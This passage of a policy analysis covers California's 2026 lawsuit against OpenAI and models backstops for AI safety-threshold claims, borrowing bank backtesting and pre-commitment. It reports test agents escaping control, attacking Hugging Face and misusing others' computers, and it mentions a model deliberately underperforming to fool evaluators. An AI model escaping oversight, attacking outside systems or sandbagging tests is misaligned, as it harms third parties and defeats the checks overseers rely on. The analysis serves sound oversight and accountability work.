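Later in September OpenAI made two judgments against its own commercial interest. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company withheld a new Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". On 25 September OpenAI also announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on 1 October, according to the state's complaint. A company has little to gain by falsely calling its own model unsafe, so OpenAI's judgment of Astra is fairly credible without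 an audit. But OpenAI was already under investigation by then, so these judgments are weak evidence of what it would have done without outside pressure.

### The investigation and the subpoena

By 6 September California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he had cleared its restructuring in exchange for a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

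On 30 September Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), said the state was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law.

The state says OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep sharing information.

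During the investigation, however, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of them.

The state's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes at least 80 of them as undisclosed, which conflicts with the 27 public reports. OpenAI may have grouped several events into one report or left out minor ones. Leaving an incident unreported did not necessarily break the law, because SB 53 did not require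 developers to report a loss of control that hurt nobody and fell outside its deception category.

### Why California used older laws

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco. The state brought two claims, one under California's unfair-competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another statute can count as unfair competition.

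The older laws fit the facts better than SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53's ban on false statements, the unfair-competition law lets the state challenge any statement that was likely to deceive the public, whatever document it appeared in and even if it was made in good faith. This matters because the state alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI could argue lies outside SB 53.

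The public-nuisance claim lets the state challenge how OpenAI runs its tests as well as what the company said about them. The remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. A California appeals court took a similar approach in 2017, when it held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting the paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that the July attack harmed one company, and that fear of a future attack on the public is not a nuisance.

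The state must also prove that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe, or at least ignored warning signs. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. It makes these allegations on "information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff does not know first-hand.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, published technical reports and an independent report, and notified affected organisations. On the day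 of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills. The fact that the problem is industry-wide may affect how much care a court expects, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring.

A legal non-profit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls that case meritless. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer to the state's complaint.

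### $2,500 per violation

California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, or $5,000 combined. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is 200 times that amount, but total penalties under the older law could still be larger. The table uses the earlier example of a false claim worth $200 million to a developer.

| | Unfair-competition law, both defendants | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
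| Most for one violation | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Total if each of 80 incidents were one violation | $400,000 | $80 million |
| Violations needed to cancel a $200 million gain if proof is certain | 40,000 | 200 |
| Violations needed if p is 25 percent | 160,000 | 800 |

The size of the fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts incidents, the fine would be trivial for OpenAI, but if it counts people who saw a misleading statement, the total could run into billions of dollars, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users according to the complaint. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted the individual communications. For a fine that large, the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements about testing to a similarly large number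 of communications or readers, which will be harder than it is for advertisements.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and a court order on how the company tests its models. The order may matter more than the money, because it could require monitoring that SB 53 leaves to each developer. A judge could appoint an independent monitor to check compliance, which would give California something close to an inspection programme for one company.

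### Where the facts came from

| Fact or allegation | Who brought it to light | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | Midas Project, from published documents | OpenAI denies a violation |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own security monitoring | Undisputed |
| The agents were running on OpenAI's test models | OpenAI, after Hugging Face's warning | Admitted |
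| OpenAI published no risk tiers for its new models | Midas Project, from published documents | OpenAI says it complies with SB 53 |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI, to the state during its investigation | Admitted, according to the state |
| OpenAI reported only 27 of these events publicly | The state, by comparison with public reports | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring | The state | Alleged |
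| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state | Alleged; OpenAI says it has cooperated |

The watchdog's findings took few resources to produce, but they covered only conflicts between public documents. The watchdog had no power to obtain the internal tests or messages that would show what OpenAI knew.

Hugging Face made the most valuable discovery, partly by luck, because the agents had attacked a technology company that was able to detect them. A smaller organisation might have noticed nothing, and outsiders are unlikely to see when agents compromise their developer's own systems.

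The state's investigation produced the figure of more than 80, which no watchdog or victim could have compiled. But Bonta opened the investigation only after the attack became public. An authority that waits for a visible incident before using its subpoena power will find hidden incidents only at developers that have already had a public incident. The state also needs to verify the figure, because it is a self-report.

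Insiders may have known more. Press reports suggest that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident. The newsletter attacksurfaceai reports that an OpenAI insider later made an anonymous disclosure. No auditor, insurer or investor appears to have uncovered any of the main facts.

A false safety-threshold claim would be harder to discover than the July attack. If OpenAI wrongly judged that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, the error would not cause a break-in that a company could quickly detect. The Midas Project would see a consistent set of documents, and Bonta would have no incident to investigate. The first evidence of the error might be a biological attack, unless an insider spoke up or an inspector checked without waiting for grounds for suspicion.

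## Choosing a combination of backstops for one safety-threshold claim

Imagine that a developer says its new model, Model M, is below the biological-weapons threshold in its safety framework. Someone designing backstops for that claim can work in this order:

1. List the ways the claim could be wrong and find a backstop that would catch each one.
2. Combine the chances of detection and work out how large the penalty must be.
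3. Look for backstops that weaken one another.
4. Check which backstops the law already provides.

### Matching backstops to failures

| What is wrong with the claim | What is likely to catch it | What is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lied about its tests | Inspectors who read the logs; an employee who ran the tests | Scorecards that rely on published documents |
| It left out a bad result | Employees; auditors who compare the claim with a full list of tests | Anyone who checks only the results it published |
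| It sincerely underestimated the model | Outside tests of the model | Whistleblowers; penalties with a good-faith exception |
| It quietly moved the threshold | A marked-up copy of the framework; a watchdog that compares versions | Outside tests of the model |

A developer's honest optimism is the hardest failure to catch. Employees who share the mistake have nothing to report, and an inspector will find logs that match the claim. Strict liability would make the developer pay, but only after someone had been hurt. An outside test can correct the claim about Model M, but one test cannot show whether the developer habitually underestimates its models. Someone has to track the accuracy of many claims to find that out, as bank supervisors do.

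### Backtesting a bank's forecasts

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose a lot of money in a day, so regulators make it hold capital, meaning funds from its owners that can absorb losses. Large banks may use their own models to calculate their risk. This gives them a reason to underestimate the risk, because capital is expensive.

Supervisors respond with backtesting, which compares past self-assessments with later results and charges the assessor for a poor record. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank supervision, sets out the procedure. Every trading day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. After 250 trading days, about a year, the supervisor counts the days on which the loss was larger than the forecast. An accurate model should produce two or three of these breaches. The supervisor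 then multiplies the bank's own estimate of its risk by a number that depends on the count:

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 13% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 17% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 22% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 25% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 28% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% |

If the bank's model estimates its risk at $1 billion, it needs $1.5 billion of capital after four breaches and $2 billion after ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model. A single trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year must calculate its capital with the regulator's standard formula instead.

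The multiplier is the same whether the bank lied or made a mistake, so the supervisor does not have to decide which happened. The bank must document and explain every breach. A day on which it cannot produce a forecast or a result also counts as a breach, so the bank cannot avoid one by losing its records.

According to the Basel Committee, the zones balance the risk of condemning an accurate model against the risk of passing an inaccurate one. If breaches on different days are independent, an accurate model has an 11 percent chance of five or more in a year. A model that underestimates risk enough to double the breach rate still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. So even with 250 results a year, backtesting often misses a fairly bad model.

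### Pre-commitment

The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) pointed out that backtests have little power to expose models that substantially underestimate losses. It considered a more radical approach, called pre-commitment, in which the regulator would not need to know whether a bank's model was any good. Each bank would name the amount of capital it wanted to hold against trading losses over the next three or six months. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would pay a penalty that grew with the excess.

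The fine can give a bank a reason to choose a sensible figure. Suppose each extra dollar of capital costs the bank one cent per quarter, and the fine is $1 for every dollar of loss above the commitment. Committing one more dollar then saves the bank $1 in fines whenever its losses exceed the commitment. The expected saving covers the one-cent cost as long as the chance of such losses is at least 1 percent, so the bank adds capital until the chance falls to 1 percent. A regulator that wanted a chance of 0.5 percent could double the fine.

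The Federal Reserve recognised that the scheme would work only if banks were reasonably sure they would have to pay the penalty. It also warned that a bank close to insolvency might ignore a penalty it would owe only after it had failed. Prescott (1997) found in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* that the proposed fines were inefficient and might have to be very high.

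In *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, Daripa and Varotto (1998) raised another problem: shareholders pay the fine, but managers and traders choose the risks. A trader who wants to be a star gains from a big win and can usually find another job after a big loss. Shareholders could restrain such traders, but only by giving up some profitable trades, so they would leave the controls fairly loose. Daripa and Varotto suggested putting a bank on probation after a breach. For a fixed period, the regulator would set the bank's capital by formula, which would limit the risks its traders could take. Traders who enjoy taking risks would then have something to lose from a breach, unless they expected to leave soon.

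Regulators kept backtesting and did not adopt pre-commitment.

### Banks still understated their risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Its main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. The overall average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the 0.63 an accurate model should produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

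Even an honest bank can have breaches in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Greater risk alone does not explain the extra breaches, because a bank with little capital should raise its forecasts to match if it takes more risk. Banks with little capital also adjusted their forecasts less when markets had been volatile.

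Their most useful finding for a designer is that banks just over the border between the green and amber zones had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues attribute this to incentives. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces most of those consequences, so a sixth adds little. In the current table, too, the fifth breach adds 0.20 to the multiplier and the sixth only 0.06. The comparison assumes that the quality of banks' models does not change abruptly at the border, which seems reasonable but is hard to check.

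Delay also weakened the penalty. A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately, possibly when desperate for it, and is penalized later, if at all. Under-reporting was therefore worst when the whole financial system was under stress.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a similar pattern in ordinary lending. From 2007, German banks could use their own models of default risk to calculate their capital requirements. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so a company could have one loan under the new rules and another under the old ones. Banks reported a lower chance of default for loans under the new rules, even for the same company in the same year. Their models underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

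The banks seem to have known that some loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. A bank might do this because the borrower had nowhere else to go, but the under-reporting was also greatest where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), concluded that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they gained more from it.

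An AI authority could likewise compare what a company reports with how it behaves when its own money is at stake. A developer might report that a model hardly speeds up AI research while its internal budget assumes the model will double the research team's output. An inspector who obtained that budget would have good reason to reopen the claim.

### Scoring claims that a model is below a threshold

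An AI version of backtesting would need a forecast that later events could prove wrong. A developer claiming that Model M is below the threshold could also state that there is at most a 5 percent chance that an outside team, given four weeks and a stated budget, will push the model over it within six months. The authority would then choose the team and give it the archived version of the model. It would record a breach if the team pushed the model over the threshold or if the developer could not supply the archived version.

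The main difficulty is the number of claims. In the earlier example, five developers each make six claims a year that a model is below a threshold, for a total of 30. The table compares a careful developer, whose claims fail as stated 5 percent of the time, with an over-optimistic one, whose claims fail 20 percent of the time. It assumes that outside teams test every claim and that failures are independent.

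| Rule for intervening | Chance of flagging the careful developer | Chance of flagging the over-optimistic one |
|---|---|---|
| Two breaches among six claims (one year) | 3% | 34% |
| Three breaches among 18 claims (three years) | 6% | 73% |

One year is too short to tell them apart reliably, and after three years the developer may have replaced both its models and its testing team. The authority could learn within months by scoring more modest predictions. For each of 50 tasks, a developer could predict a range that it expects to contain the outside team's score 80 percent of the time. About ten misses would be normal, and 25 would suggest a problem, although misses on similar tasks tend to occur together, so each adds less evidence than an independent miss would.

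Several other difficulties have no close parallel in banking:

- A bank's losses are a fact, but a failed attempt to cross a threshold may only mean that the outside team was weak. The authority could include some models that are known to be over the threshold, to see whether the team finds them.
- Testing methods improve. A developer should allow for six months of better prompting and tools, but it would be unfair to charge it for a method that somebody invented three years later.
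- A model that deliberately underperforms could fool the developer and the outside team in the same way.
- A breach at a bank costs money. If Model M can help a novice make a pathogen, six months may be too long to wait, and nobody can recall a model whose weights the developer has published.

Because of the last problem, backtesting can improve a developer's next claim but cannot make the current one safe. For the most dangerous thresholds, the authority should have the outside test done before release and use the developer's record to decide how long and thorough the test should be. A developer with a good record might face a two-week test, and one with a poor record an eight-week test. The delay would itself penalize the managers who want to launch.

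The banking evidence also suggests that each breach should add about as much to the charge as the one before, so that a developer with a bad record still has something to lose. The authority should test more claims when a developer is under the most pressure, for example just after a rival's release or before a share sale.

Pre-commitment could work for AI too. A developer would name the highest score it expected an outside team to reach, and a higher number would require stronger safeguards at release. If each extra point cost $2 million in safeguards, and the developer owed $40 million for every point by which the outside team exceeded the number, it would do best to raise the number until the chance of the team exceeding it was 5 percent. The developer could then choose its own tests, since it would pay for choosing bad ones. But the objections from banking apply here too. A developer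 facing bankruptcy or a manager about to leave might name a low number and hope the outside team didn't exceed it. Probation would help with managers who stay. For example, an outside body could set the safeguards for the developer's models for a year.

### Combining the chances of detection

Backtesting deals with optimism. For lies and omissions, the designer needs the probability p that at least one backstop will discover and prove the falsehood. Assume that inspectors have a 10 percent chance, whistleblowers 25 percent and auditors 15 percent. Adding these up would give 50 percent, but that counts some falsehoods twice. If the three work independently, the chance that all of them miss is

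0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.574

so p is about 43 percent. A false claim that gains the developer $200 million then needs a penalty of about $470 million, compared with $800 million if whistleblowers were the only backstop.

But the three will often fail together, because an inspector and an auditor may both rely on the same test log, and a whistleblower may need it to prove anything. A developer that keeps no log and tells only two people about a bad result makes all three less likely to succeed. In the next table, each backstop's average chance of success stays the same except in the last two rows.

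| How the backstops relate | p | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43% | $470 million |
| Useless for half of false claims and twice as good for the rest | 36% | $556 million |
| Inspectors and auditors find only what whistleblowers also report | 25% | $800 million |
| Independent, but each half as good as assumed | 23% | $865 million |
| All useless, because the developer can always avoid leaving evidence | 0% | No penalty is enough |

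Nobody has measured these chances for AI developers, so the designer should use a range. The penalty has to be about $865 million if the chance is 23 percent, falling to about $470 million at 43 percent.

When the backstops tend to fail together, it helps to add one that relies on different evidence. In the second row, half of false claims leave no useful records. Adding another backstop that depends on records, with an average chance of 20 percent, raises p from 36 to 42 percent, whereas adding an outside test of the model, which has a 20 percent chance whether or not records exist, raises p to 49 percent.

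An outside test can show that the claim was wrong, but not that the developer knew it was wrong or was careless. The extra detection therefore has its full effect only if the law counts missing records against the developer. A legislature could borrow the Basel rule on missing figures and presume a claim unreasonable if the developer cannot produce the tests behind it.

Backstops can also work better together than separately. An employee's report may be true but impossible to prove. If employees reported 40 percent of false claims, and the state could prove half of those false on the employee's word, it would catch 20 percent of all false claims. If inspectors could immediately secure the logs after a report, and the state could then prove 80 percent of the reported claims false, it would catch 32 percent.

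More backstops also mean more false alarms. If each of the three had a 2 percent chance of getting an honest developer penalised, the combined chance, q, would be about 6 percent. Only the difference between p and q deters lying, so the penalty would have to rise from $470 million to about $544 million.

Few laws provide penalties of this size. California, New York and Illinois could together collect at most $3 million for a first violation of their three laws. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which reaches $470 million at a turnover of about $15.7 billion, but this limit applies to false answers to regulators, not to public claims. According to FPF, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $5 billion in computing, the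 first penalty could have been $500 million, which would have been large enough.

### When backstops weaken one another

A developer's own promises can replace some of these backstops only if the developer keeps them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

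The first two results are compatible because close monitoring is different from a threat. A company that volunteers under regular inspection may well intend to keep its commitment, while one that volunteers to escape prosecution may be trying to delay the case. The facilities chose whether to make commitments, so the more conscientious ones may simply have volunteered earlier. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

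These findings are a reason not to relax inspections of an AI developer just because it has published an impressive safety framework. They also suggest caution about promises a developer makes to settle a case. If California and OpenAI settle their lawsuit, for example, the state would be wise to insist on outside monitoring as well as new commitments from the company.

Penalties can also discourage candour. In the example above, staying silent costs $200 million on average, so a charge just under that would normally draw a confession. But a confession may also bring private lawsuits. If those would cost L, and would follow whether the developer confessed or got caught, the charge for confessing has to be less than

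pF − (1 − p)L

With p at 43 percent, F at $470 million and L at $100 million, the limit falls from $200 million to about $143 million. An authority that ignored the private suits and charged $190 million would receive no confessions.

The same problem could ruin backtesting. If every breach became evidence in a lawsuit, developers would fight over access, choose easy thresholds and dispute each result. Banks tolerate backtesting partly because five breaches bring a higher capital charge rather than prosecution. An AI authority could treat a breach as grounds for more testing and require separate proof of carelessness or deceit before imposing a false-statement penalty.

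An audit can weaken a false-statement penalty, because a developer that has paid for a favourable audit can cite it as proof that its claim was reasonable, even if the auditor saw only what the developer chose to show. To prevent this, the law could allow a developer to rely on an audit only when the developer gave the auditor the complete list of tests and someone else chose the auditor.

Large penalties also make vague claims more attractive, so a legislature that raises the penalty should first, or at the same time, specify what a threshold claim must contain.

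### What the law provides for Model M

The next table shows which backstops would apply to the claim about Model M in early December 2026, assuming the developer is large enough to have the most extensive duties.

| Backstop | California | New York | Illinois | EU | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a false safety claim | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | In force, for answers to the Commission | General fraud laws only |
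| Inspection by lot | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Yearly outside audit | Missing | Missing | From 2028 | Missing | Proposed |
| Whistleblower protection | In force, employees only | In force, general law | From January 2027 | In force | Proposed |
| Whistleblower reward | Fraud on the state only | Fraud on the state only | Fraud on the state only | Missing | Fraud on investors or government only |
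| Victims' right to sue | In force, general law | In force, general law | In force, general law | In force; software rules from 9 December 2026 | No general right |
| Compulsory insurance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Backtesting | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Having three attorneys general enforce such laws instead of one should raise p somewhat, but all three will mostly read the same published documents. The Illinois audit may make more difference outside the state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

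Unlike the states, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, either if a developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It could therefore retest Model M, although the Act does not require it to choose models at random.

New York could fill some of its gaps fastest, because its new AI office can make rules. California relies on recommendations to its legislature even for updating definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's office could probably require developers to forecast what outside testers will find, but larger fines would need a new statute.

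Some analysts would not fill every gap yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency should come first. AI is changing quickly, which is a good reason not to write test methods into statute, but a weaker reason to go without inspections or preserved records, since these would be useful whatever tests are used.

### Whether federal law will displace the state rules

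All of this could change if Congress overrides (pre-empts) the state laws. The federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can override these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

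EPIC is right that a presidential order cannot override state law on its own. A federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and a federal regulation can too if Congress has given the agency that power, so EPIC's position on agencies needs a qualification. Congress does not appear to have given any agency that power over frontier AI safety. A court could still strike down a state law on other grounds, for example by ruling that a disclosure duty violates freedom of speech.

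The most detailed attempt in Congress is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), specifically those on AI development (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). In exchange, it would require audits of leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*), whereas Illinois will require them once a year.

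House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft does not appear to have become law by early December.

OpenAI published its own plan two days before the draft appeared. It calls the plan "reverse federalism" because Congress would turn the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and then pre-empt the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the plan would also require developers to hire an auditor every year and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each leading model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could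 go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that it could leave the country for years with neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the evaluation methods, common definitions and qualified auditors that the federal system needs would take years to build. Khan also doubts that the audits would catch much, since they would test whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its published report was complete. Because there are only about five leading developers, Khan suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry.

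For Model M, if pre-emption removed the auditors and halved the whistleblowers' chance of exposing a false claim, p would fall from 43 to 21 percent, and the penalty needed would double to about $940 million. The available penalty might fall to zero if the federal law removed the state bans on false statements without replacing them. General laws on fraud, unfair competition and injury would probably survive a ban on state rules about AI development, but that would depend on how Congress defined "development", and developers would have an incentive to argue for a broad definition.

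Congress could avoid the gap by pre-empting each state rule only once its federal replacement is in place. For example, Illinois's audit duty would lapse only after federal auditors had completed a first round of audits, and the state bans on false statements would lapse only when a federal ban with at least equal penalties took effect.
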